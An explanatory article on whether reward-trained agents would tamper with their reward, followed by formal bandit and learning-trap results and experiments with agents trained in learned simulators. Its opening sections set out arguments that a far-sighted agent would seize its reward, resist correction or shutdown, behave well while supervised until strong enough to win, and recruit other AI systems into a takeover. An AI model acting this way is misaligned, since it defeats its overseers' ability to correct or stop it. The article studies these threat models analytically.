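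One of the interviewers raised essentially Bach's objection, that an agent can change its own memory more easily than it can take over the world. Cohen replied that if an agent only changes the memory cell that holds its reward, people will notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day. To get lasting reward, it must also stop them. On this view, the Lebowski theorem compares the wrong two tasks, because an agent that plans far ahead has to protect the change to its reward as well as make it.

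Bostrom had made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent that controls its own reward can still use resources to make the reward last longer or to lower the chance of losing it, for example by building backup systems.

### Which assumptions are doubtful

Cohen says that several of the assumptions can fail. He has designed an agent that violates the second, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. The fourth fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment would take up too much of the short period it cares about. Such an agent would also have no reason to build a fortress.

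The third assumption seems the most uncertain, because it depends on what a particular agent finds plausible before it has relevant evidence. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than "I am on Earth, a computer is simulating a chess game, and I get reward when that computer records a win". The program would never use a move to test the second idea. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has most of what it needs to describe the proximal model, so that model adds little complexity. How much it would add for a real neural network is an empirical question that the argument does not settle.

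Designers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen points out that the agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. He thinks enough such complications might make an agent ignore the proximal model altogether, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

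The fifth and sixth assumptions concern power. One interviewer observed that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is very hard. But he rejects the idea that other advanced AI systems would prevent a takeover. He argues that if they seek reward too, the strongest one can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument holds only if the other systems do seek reward and would trust the offer.

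Cohen's argument is hard to test. He doubts that a somewhat advanced agent would try anything of the kind, because it would expect people to switch it off. His theory therefore predicts that a supervised agent will behave well until it becomes strong enough to win.

### Agents that guard against counterfeit utility

Stephen Omohundro gives a different argument against passivity in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, and which keeps a count of its wins in memory. It could raise the count without playing, but its model of the world predicts that doing so would win no games and would leave it playing less chess. The machine therefore rejects that plan and protects the counter against tampering, which would produce what Omohundro calls counterfeit utility.

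Hibbard's proof that an agent would not rewrite its utility to suit the delusion box relies on the same idea. The proof rules out wireheading by the chess machine only if the machine's utility refers to games and not to the number in memory.

Omohundro and Cohen thus both expect an agent that actively protects its measurements. Omohundro's agent keeps them accurate because it needs accurate measurements to win games, while Cohen's agent keeps them high. Omohundro's agent could still be dangerous, because it too has reasons to avoid being switched off.

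### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

All these arguments start from an agent that already has a definite aim. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards does not generally produce an agent that aims at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting the reward and completing the task. His essay covers model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward without modeling the environment.

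In these methods, reward changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button. It may also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is, which is a reason not to press.

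Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without making that people's overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

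Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries every action. Turner notes that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would wirehead, so he does not dispute Ring and Orseau's mathematics, but he objects to using it to predict what trained networks will do.

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done without pursuing reward. For example, an agent might have to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what earns points in each game within the first few attempts. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

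This reply shows that a versatile agent needs to track its score, but tracking the score isn't enough to make it a reward optimizer. A player who wants to win fairly also uses the score to learn the rules, and stops treating it as evidence once someone has tampered with the scoreboard. Everitt and Hutter's constrained agent treats reward in much the same way. A reward optimizer and a fair player behave alike until they get a chance to cheat, so we can't tell from success at the games which kind training has produced.

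Another reply concerns when the agent learns. The forum post *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent tries to bring about from the success metrics that shape those targets. Once training ends, the agent still pursues its targets, but the metrics no longer shape them. In people and other continual learners, both processes run at the same time. An agent that keeps learning while in use can therefore acquire new targets from the rewards it receives, including those it obtains by accident or by tampering. Turner's robot would be safer if it were kept away from the button until it understood what pressing it would do, as Turner himself advises.

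Turner partly revised his position in 2025. He had argued that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. He now says he had not understood that language models could have such thoughts from the start, because they first learn from large amounts of text. Training them on human feedback may well strengthen those thoughts. He concludes that experiments have to settle the question.

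### What each position predicts

The positions differ most clearly on what an agent would do with control over its reward and how it would respond to an attempt to take that control away.

| Position | If the agent can set its own reward | If someone then tries to correct it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Bach's passivity | Sets it to the maximum and stops working | Does not resist |
| Ring and Orseau; Cohen, Hutter and Osborne; Bostrom | Sets it to the maximum, if it can keep it there | Resists if it plans far enough ahead and expects to lose reward |
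| Omohundro's counterfeit utility | Leaves it accurate and guards it | Resists if this would stop it achieving its goal |
| Turner | Usually has no wish to raise it, unless training strengthened that wish | Depends on the goals that training produced |

Seeing an agent seize control of its reward would not settle whether passivity or Cohen's account is right. Turner cites Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might take over the reward button just to stop people from using it to change the AI's values, so one would also need to see whether the agent then pressed it. An experiment could also vary how far ahead the agent plans and whether anything threatens its reward. If an agent with a long horizon stayed idle while someone visibly prepared to remove its reward, even though it could easily prevent this, that would support passivity. If it acted to keep the reward high while neglecting its original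 task, that would support Cohen's account.

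## Formal results on learners whose choices limit what they see

A learner sees only the results of its own choices, so it can stop receiving evidence against its beliefs without tampering with its reward or sensors, even if everything it sees is accurate. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees the reward from that option but not what the others would have given. It can exploit, by taking the option that looks best so far, or explore, by trying one it knows less about.

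### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a learner has two options. The safe one succeeds 50% of the time, and the learner knows this. The new one succeeds 60% of the time, but the learner starts with a uniform prior, meaning it considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The learner always takes the option that looks better, and tries the new one on ties.

After s successes and f failures with the new option, the learner estimates that option's success rate as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, tied with the safe option, and falls below 1/2 only when failures outnumber successes. The learner then switches to the safe option. Results from the safe option give no information about the new one, so the estimate never changes again and the switch is permanent.

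Let x be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. The first attempt fails with probability 0.4, which puts failures ahead immediately. It succeeds with probability 0.6, and failures must then gain two on successes. Each gain of one has probability x, so both happen with probability x². Therefore x = 0.4 + 0.6x², which has solutions 1 and 2/3. The correct solution is 2/3 because successes tend to pull ahead of failures in the long run. The learner therefore abandons the better option permanently with probability 2/3, most often after a single attempt.

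The learner locks in after one failure, even though it still assigns a 25% probability to the new option being better than the safe one. Showing it one success from outside would restore the tie, and it would try the new option again, at least briefly.

A learner that plans beyond its next attempt, unlike the one in this example, can still fail to learn the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and who plans optimally, including for the value of what it would learn from each sale. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that even this seller may never learn the true relationship. The result requires the seller to value later profits less than earlier ones.

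In the two-option example, a learner that plans ahead can still mistakenly give up on the new option, though more patience makes this rarer. Suppose it values each attempt at 90% of the one before. After two failures at the start, which have a probability of 16%, it estimates the new option's success rate at 25%, so a third try would lower its expected successes on that attempt by 0.25. Even if that try revealed the exact success rate, the information would be worth only about 0.14 of a success, so the learner stops. If it values each attempt at 99% of the one before, it stops after at most four initial failures, which have a probability of 2.6%.

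### When a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always takes the option that looks best, so it can give up on one that is better. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that this failure is general in two-armed bandits, including for learners that use Bayes' rule with priors from a family that includes the uniform prior. In their example of online reviews, each customer reads all earlier reviews, picks the product that looks better and adds a review, and the whole population can give up on the better product even though no customer made an error.

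In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give an exact condition for when a greedy learner can get permanently stuck on an inferior option, in problems with a finite number of possible worlds. They define a decoy as a possible world in which an inferior option would be the best one and would have the same average reward as it really does. In the two-option example, every world in which the new option succeeds less than half the time is a decoy, because the safe option would then be best and would still succeed 50% of the time. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each option has some probability, possibly very small, of choosing the decoy's best option forever.

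If there is no decoy, the greedy learner succeeds, but so does nearly any sensible method. For example, a learner that knows the two success rates add up to 110% can work out from the safe option's 50% that the other succeeds 60% of the time. Greedy learners can also do well when the circumstances of each choice vary enough, because different options then look best at different times and the learner ends up trying them all, though this requires a fairly simple relationship between circumstances and payoffs. Slivkins and colleagues find that without such variety, greedy learners fail in almost all instances of several common types of problem.

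### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

If the new option succeeds only 40% of the time, failures are certain to outnumber successes at some point, on average after five attempts. The learner therefore corrects an overestimate quickly by trying the option, but an underestimate persists because it keeps the learner from trying the option.

This protection against overestimates fails if the learner tests the option in a simulator that has the same error. Suppose the option succeeds 60% of the time in the simulator but 40% of the time in reality. With probability one third, simulated failures never outnumber simulated successes, and the learner keeps practising the worse option and grows more confident that its success rate is 60%.

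Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the bias against options that start badly the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They argue that people and organisations can seem to dislike risk and change when they are only repeating what has worked. The two-option learner can give the same impression. If the new option succeeds exactly 50% of the time, making it as good as the safe one, the formula gives a probability of 0.5/0.5 = 1 that the learner will abandon it. The learner has no dislike of the unknown, but an observer who saw it always end up with the familiar option might conclude that it does.

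Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument for this bias from learners who avoid an option completely to those who take fewer samples of it when they think it is worse. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a learner tries it three more times after an initial success but only once more after an initial failure. Its estimate then averages 62.5% after an initial success and 25% after an initial failure. The overall average is about 44%, below the true 50%, because the learner gathers less new evidence to offset a bad first impression. There is evidence of a similar asymmetry in people.

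Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe a related "self-fulfilling bias" in algorithms that learn from data shaped by their own decisions. A biased estimate affects the algorithm's choices, which affect the data for its next estimate. Li, Luo and Zhang correct this bias with instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on variation unrelated to the source of the bias, and prove that the corrected algorithm recovers the true values.

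### Self-confirming equilibrium

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as a stable situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game, but they can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including how they would respond to moves that nobody makes.

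For example, a shopkeeper believes that her rival would start a ruinous price war if she cut her prices. The rival would in fact do nothing. She keeps her prices high, there is no price war, and every day is just as she expected.

Some self-confirming equilibria have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but the conditions for this are easy to get wrong. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of Fudenberg and Levine's theorems about these conditions and proved a corrected version.

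A single learner can end up in a similar position. In one example by Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that demand follows one of two straight lines. The best price is 0.78 on the first line and 1.33 on the second. The lines cross at a price of 1, where half of customers buy in either case. If the seller gives the second line a probability of two thirds, the price with the highest expected profit on the next sale is 1. Since demand at that price is the same on both lines, the probability stays at two thirds, the price stays at 1, and the seller never finds out which line is true. The seller loses 8% of the possible profit if it is the first line and 6% if it is the second.

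A seller who looks only one sale ahead may drift towards this price from a different starting point. Harrison and colleagues prove that sellers learn the truth exponentially fast if they use only prices at which the two lines differ by at least a fixed amount. They also give two modified versions of the short-sighted rule that keep total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

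In later work, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) contrast this kind of trap with a policy maker who adopts a bad policy because of a false belief. The policy's consequences provide evidence that the belief was wrong. In an undesirable self-confirming equilibrium, the action that follows from the false belief produces no evidence against it, so play may never leave the equilibrium unless players experiment enough with actions they think are inferior.

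### Dogmatic priors

AIXI is the ideal learner on which Ring and Orseau based their agents. Whether it experiments enough depends on the probability it initially assigns to each computable world. It assigns more probability to worlds with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on which reference computer runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of reference computer can prevent AIXI from ever exploring.

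A "dogmatic" prior can be constructed for any computable policy, however poor. It gives very high probability to a world that behaves normally for as long as the agent follows that policy, and leaves a little for all other worlds. If the agent ever deviates, the favored world gives it a reward of 0 forever, an outcome called "hell".

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent assigns 99% probability to the hell world, where deviating from the policy pays nothing, and 1% to all other worlds combined. Deviating is then worth at most 1% of the maximum, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. While the agent follows the policy, every observation is as likely in the hell world as in the ordinary worlds taken together, so the hell world's probability stays at 99% whatever the agent observes.

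Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 and random guessing earns 1/2, but an agent with the matching dogmatic prior keeps to the worse policy. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. It correctly learns how much its own policy earns, but falsely believes that deviating leads to hell. A single positive reward after a deviation would reduce the probability of hell to zero.

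Leike and Hutter concede that such a prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require that the reference computer and some standard computer each be easy to simulate on the other, but the same problem would then apply to the choice of standard computer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of possible worlds that don't contain the agent's own mixture of predictions.

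One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It succeeds at bit prediction whatever its prior, because the threat of later punishment can't deter it. An agent that looks further and further ahead also does well in worlds with a finite number of states where it can always get from any state to any other. The result shows that ideal reasoning does not by itself guarantee exploration, but not how often real learners have priors that deter it.

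### Urns and early luck

A learner with no beliefs can also become fixed on one choice if it repeats what has been rewarded. Mathematicians study this with urn models. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers many variants and their applications in statistics, biology and economics.

The classic version, Pólya's urn, starts with one red and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls gradually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early draws matter most because an extra ball changes the proportions much more when the urn holds few balls. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share of red will probably be between about 60% and 78%. Both colours keep being drawn, however long the process runs.

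The result changes if the probability of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. One colour eventually takes all the remaining draws, which is lock-in in the strict sense and depends on chance alone. In 54% of such urns, the first colour drawn also takes every later draw.

In both versions, every draw adds a ball, as if every choice were a success. Suppose instead that a draw adds a ball only when it succeeds, and that red succeeds 60% of the time and blue 50%. If the probability of drawing a color is proportional to its number of balls, the share of red approaches 100%, whatever happened early on. The approach is slow because the number of blue balls still grows as roughly the 5/6th power of the number of red ones. If the probability is instead proportional to the square of the number of balls, early luck can still make blue dominate permanently.

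Real differences in success can overcome early luck if the learner keeps choosing both options often enough, but not if it rewards itself whatever it does. Majority-vote reward similarly trains a language model towards its own most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### Models that learn from their own actions

The two-option learner weighs its evidence correctly but gets too little of it. The sequence models that Ortega and colleagues describe make errors even when they keep receiving evidence, because they treat their own actions as evidence about the world. The model in the box example did this when it treated its choice of box as proof of where the prize was.

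Their longer example is a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the expert picks an arm, the odds that it is the best rather than any given other arm should rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. When the model picks an arm itself, the odds should not change until it sees the result. A payout should then multiply them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure should divide them by 3.

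A deluded model also applies the factor of 6 to its own picks. A pick followed by a payout then multiplies the odds by 18. A pick followed by a real failure still doubles them, because the factor for the pick outweighs the failure. Four pulls of a bad arm typically give one payout and three failures, which should reduce the odds to a ninth, but the deluded model multiplies them by 144.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of the deluded model, each 20 rounds long. In one, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times, received 5 payouts, and never tried the best arm. In another, it mostly pulled a different bad arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its actions as interventions, so that it learned only from their results, it tried more arms and ended up mostly on the best one in all three of its runs. These six runs illustrate the effect but are too few to estimate how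 often it occurs.

The same mistake can arise in language models, whose own words become part of the text they use to predict the next ones. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that there are tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question. They also warn that retraining a model on data that includes its own output will only confirm its biases.

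Repairing the delusion requires knowing which parts of a sequence the model produced and what the expert knew when acting. The proposed training method lets the model act, then asks an expert what they would have done in the same situation. The model's score depends on the probability it assigned to the expert's action, not on the action it took itself. An expert must therefore be available during training. When the method was proposed, how to do the same from recordings alone was an open problem. The delusion matters little when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew, because the model then has little left to infer from its own actions.

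### What exploration guarantees and what it costs

A learner that keeps trying every option will eventually correct any estimate that those trials contradict. If the new option's success rate is 60%, the two-option learner will eventually discover this by trying it at least once in every 100 attempts. If the rate is 40%, trying it once in every 100 attempts loses an average of one success per 1,000 attempts. A learner that stays with the safe option when the new one's rate is 60% loses an average of 100 successes over the same number of attempts. The best bandit algorithms explore less as they learn more, so their total loss on a given problem grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

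Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise adaptation also reduces the hot stove effect, but the learner then stays longer with poor options. For example, the two-option learner could give up only once failures outnumber successes by a larger margin.

| Lead of failures needed to give up | Chance of abandoning a 60% option | Average attempts spent on a 40% option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
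| 2 | 44% | 10 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 50 |

Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that are optimistic about options they have seldom tried. The probability of failure can fall exponentially as optimism increases, but to eliminate it, optimism has to grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts. When all learners see each other's results, a small fraction of optimists is enough to prevent much of the loss.

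Slivkins and colleagues note that an experiment may be wasteful or risky for the current user while mostly benefiting later users, and that a platform can't force people to try new products. People may still explore too little when they do it for their own sake, for instance by trying a few ways of prompting an AI system before settling on one. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model users who each make several attempts, see all earlier results and explore only as far as it helps them personally. Under fairly mild conditions, the population still gives up on the better of two options with positive probability, for any fixed number of attempts per user. This can be avoided in some cases, such as when rewards aren't random and a user with two attempts cares only about the better result. The first user then tries both options, and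 later users can see which is better.

All these guarantees assume that the learner can recover from a bad trial. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, Tor Lattimore's agent, which adds extra exploration to a Bayesian learner. In every computable world, the average gap between the reward it can expect and the most it could still get shrinks to zero, whatever its prior. But to achieve this, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

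The words "could still achieve" also weaken the guarantee. If the agent falls into a trap it can't leave, the best it could still achieve may be close to nothing, and the agent can meet the standard by doing as well as possible there. Even a small risk adds up if exploration never ends. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying a robot each time, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trials and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

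Refusing to explore is the right decision if deviating really is fatal, but a mistake if hell exists only in the agent's prior. The agent can't tell which is true while it keeps to its routine, because its observations are the same in both cases. Finding out without risking the agent requires an outside check, such as a trial with a cheap copy of the robot or a simulator that doesn't share the agent's errors.

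## Experiments with agents trained inside a learned simulator

A learned simulator can be accurate on average and still greatly overrate the plan an agent chooses. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are equally good in reality. The simulator scores each plan with an independent error, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The errors roughly cancel out across the ten plans, but the agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most favourable error. That error averages 1.54 with ten plans, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.

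Running the chosen plan through the simulator again only repeats the error, so it takes a real trial to expose it.

When plans differ in true value, choosing by simulated score still helps. If the true values and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten plans scores 2.18 above average. Half of that is error, so the agent gains 1.09, compared with 1.54 from a perfect simulator. If the errors are three times as large as the true differences, the real gain falls to 0.49 and the overstatement rises to 4.38.

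Training a policy is this kind of search, through far more than ten candidates. It can lead the policy into situations the recordings don't cover, where the simulator's errors are largest.

### Simulated Doom with adjustable randomness

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built their simulator of Doom from 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tried many values for them and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest in the simulator. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and surviving for an average of 750 steps counts as solving the task.

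In early runs, the agent found movements that kept simulated monsters from firing. Ha and Schmidhuber say this was easy because the policy visited situations far from those in the recordings, where the simulator was wrong, and because it received the predictor's internal state as an input. They compare this input to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

Their simulator sampled each next moment from a range of possibilities, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the sampling was. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in the actual game.

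| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The failure at 0.10 differs from the fireball trick. At that temperature, the simulator never switched to a continuation in which a monster's fireball forms, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy got a nearly perfect score without a trick, so the scores gave training almost no way to tell good policies from bad ones. The resulting policy did about as well as random play.

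Raising the temperature made the monsters fire again. It also made tricks less dependable, because a movement that puts out a fireball in one simulated run may not work in the next. A policy had to survive many versions of the same situation, including some harsher than the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the agent learned less.

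A temperature of 0.10 gave the highest simulated score and 1.15 the second lowest. Only tests in the real game showed which setting worked, so the added randomness did not remove the need for those tests.

### Repeated collapse in a ten-hero game

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, preprint, October 2026) applied the same approach to a much larger game. Two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes lined with towers, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. The policy controlled one team, and a network that comes with the game controlled the other. The policy learned only in simulation, in stretches of 1,400 time steps. A small neural network predicted the state of all 206 units, and hand-written rules supplied some details, such as when new units appear.

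Changes to the reward and longer simulated runs raised the policy's win rate in real games from zero to 33.7% on the radiant side of the map. The simulator gave out too many experience points, and the largest gain came when Kieto halved the reward for them and added rewards for steps towards winning.

Further training then failed repeatedly. In two runs, the policy climbed to about 30 real wins in 60 games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Together, the two runs needed nine restarts from an earlier policy. The policy collapsed even though Kieto was continually retraining the simulator on the policy's latest real games. Making each update a third as large did not change how many updates the collapse took.

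In one of these runs, Kieto compared real wins with other measures. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Reward in the simulator | 0.23 |
| Experience points in the simulator | 0.29 |
| Deaths in the simulator | 0.16 |
| Towers in the simulator | −0.10 |
| Entropy of the policy | −0.37 |
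| Kills in real games | 0.84 |
| Deaths in real games | 0.82 |

Real kills and deaths fell together because the policy was learning to avoid fights. In the simulator, dying lowered the reward and safe play earned too many experience points, so avoiding fights scored well. In reality, games ran to the time limit, which did not count as a win.

The policy's entropy tended to rise as its wins fell, though the relationship was weak, so the policy did not grow more certain as it got worse. As in Metoyer's puzzle, an agent's performance could suffer badly without its choices becoming more concentrated.

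All these correlations come from a single run. Kills and deaths come from the same real games as the wins, so we would expect them to track wins more closely than simulated measures do. The list also has no measure of uncertainty in the simulator's predictions, which might have given some warning.

### What stopped the collapse

Kieto stopped the collapse with a penalty for moving away from an anchor, the policy with the best real results so far. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more of 300 fresh radiant games. In a side experiment with one run per variant, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and adding an anchor penalty prevented it. The main run combined both changes with continual retraining. It needed no restarts and reached a win rate of 70.2% (421 of 600 games).

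Kieto restarted the collapsed policies, so these runs don't show whether a policy would have recovered by itself with more training. They are evidence of a repeated failure that didn't appear in the simulated scores, but not of lock-in.

In the kinds of games the old simulator learned from, 71% of the tower falls it predicted really happened. In the final policy's own games, only 29% did, and the simulator predicted 1.79 times as many falls as there were. Retraining raised the first figure to 52% and lowered the second to 1.16. To measure the benefit to the policy, Kieto froze both simulators and trained the same starting policy in each, using two runs per simulator. The policy initially won 53% of real games. It won 49.0% after training in the old simulator and 58.2% after training in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

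Selecting the best-looking candidate also inflates results from real tests. The policy that looked best before the loop began won 45% of the 60 games used to choose between policies, but only 34% of 300 games that Kieto had set aside for reporting. At a 34% win rate, a result from 60 games has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best result among ten equally good policies would be about 9 points too high on average. The real game was a valid outside check for each policy, but estimating the winner's strength required different games from those used to choose it.

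The policy's skills largely matched what the simulator got right. Towers fell at about the right rate in the retrained simulator, and the policy destroyed about ten of them per real game, compared with six for the supplied opponent. But stuns were 17% as common in the simulator as in real games, and hero deaths were 42% as common. In real games, the policy stunned an enemy before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the opponent, and lost 3.3 heroes for each kill. Kieto presents this connection between the simulator's accuracy and the policy's skills as an inference that still needs an experiment, and notes that the policy played much the same way before the simulator was retrained.

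The study is limited to one author's work on one game with one opponent, with a single run of each version of the full system. The policy won no games on the other side of the map. The supplied opponent also loses every game there when it plays itself, but it wins every game on the radiant side, in less than half the time. The final step from 53.0% to 70.2% combined the anchor with removing the death penalty, so it doesn't measure the anchor's effect alone.

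### False success in robot training

Kieto could run about 46,000 real games, most of them to test policies. Robots are too slow and fragile for that many trials. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with policies that had learned from demonstrations how to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They then trained these policies inside a network that generates video of what each movement would lead to. A second network gave a reward when the task appeared complete in the video.

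This can produce a false success even if the second network judges the images correctly. For example, the video may show a gripper closing around an object that it would have missed in reality, and training then rewards that movement.

Jiang and colleagues tested the policies in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks that does not depend on the learned video model. During training, success in the generated video kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged. The gap narrowed after the researchers retrained the video model on runs by the improved policy.

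They also varied the recordings used to train the video model. When the video model was trained on 1,500 runs by the original policy, the trained policy averaged 75.8% success on two sets of tasks. Adding 1,000 more runs by the original policy raised this average to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. So recordings of the agent's current behaviour were much more useful than additional recordings of its old behaviour.

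The gains carried over to physical robots. With three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task, the average success rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, which still failed most of the time.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the simulator unchanged and tries to detect its false clips. The detector is trained by comparing generated clips with recordings of what actually followed the same movements. It gives each new clip a score H from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable), and the agent's reward is multiplied by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a successful clip with a score of 1 still receives 70% of its reward.

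To test the detector, people labelled 50 clips and judged 18 to be false. The detector would score a randomly chosen false clip worse than a randomly chosen faithful one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality would do so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In this small sample, the false clips tended to look better than the faithful ones, so a person checking for blurred or broken images could easily have been misled. The detector's success also shows that a simulated clip can contain signs that it is unreliable, although the detector had to learn those signs from real outcomes.

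The method raised average success on three sets of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. Training in the same simulator without the detector reached 60.9%. With α at 0.3, the detector raised success by 8.0 points on one set and 2.6 on another but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, which did better with a stronger penalty. Chen and colleagues based their comparison version on Jiang and colleagues' method but left out its retraining step, so the results do not show that detecting false clips works better than retraining. In physical tests, with only 20 trials per task, the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the version without the detector in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

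### How much simulator error can mislead

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on how far a policy's simulated total reward can be from its real total. Let e be the simulator's largest error in predicting any single reward, and d its largest error in predicting any next state. Future rewards count less by a factor γ per step. The gap is then at most

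e/(1 − γ) + d × γR(1 + P)/((1 − γ)(1 − γG)).

R is the most the reward can change per unit change in the state, and P is the same limit for the policy's action. G is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states. The formula holds only if γG is below 1.

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and P = 0.5, the formula multiplies a reward error by 10. It multiplies an error in the predicted state by about 42 if small differences shrink by a quarter at each step (G = 0.75), and by about 245 if they grow by 5% per step. If they grow by 12%, the formula no longer gives a limit.

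The limit applies to any policy that changes its actions smoothly enough, including one that training found by exploiting the simulator. Among these policies, the one with the highest simulated total therefore has a real total at most twice the limit below the best. But e and d are the largest errors anywhere, and tests on recorded data cannot establish them. In the ten-hero game, the old simulator had low error on familiar games but high error on games the policy played.

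The limit held in all 525 small test problems with known errors, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. It is therefore little help in predicting how well a particular policy will transfer to the real environment.

Timor and colleagues also separate random errors in reward from systematic ones. Random errors that average to zero make training noisier, and more runs reduce the noise. A systematic error generally pushes the policy in the wrong direction no matter how many runs are added. The excess experience points in the ten-hero game seem to be a systematic error, so more simulated play would not have removed it.

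More recordings may also improve some parts of a simulator much more than others. In one artificial environment, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much data reduces the error in predicted rewards by about 89% but the error in predicted states by only about 22%.

### Comparing the remedies

Shortening simulated runs leaves less time for errors to build up. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going seriously wrong, 98.5% of 15-step runs avoid this, but only 25% of 1,400-step runs do. Agents of this kind typically practise in runs of 15 to 20 steps that start from real situations, according to Kieto. But short runs leave out later consequences, such as winning a game that takes over 5,000 steps, and they can still contain errors that bring immediate reward.

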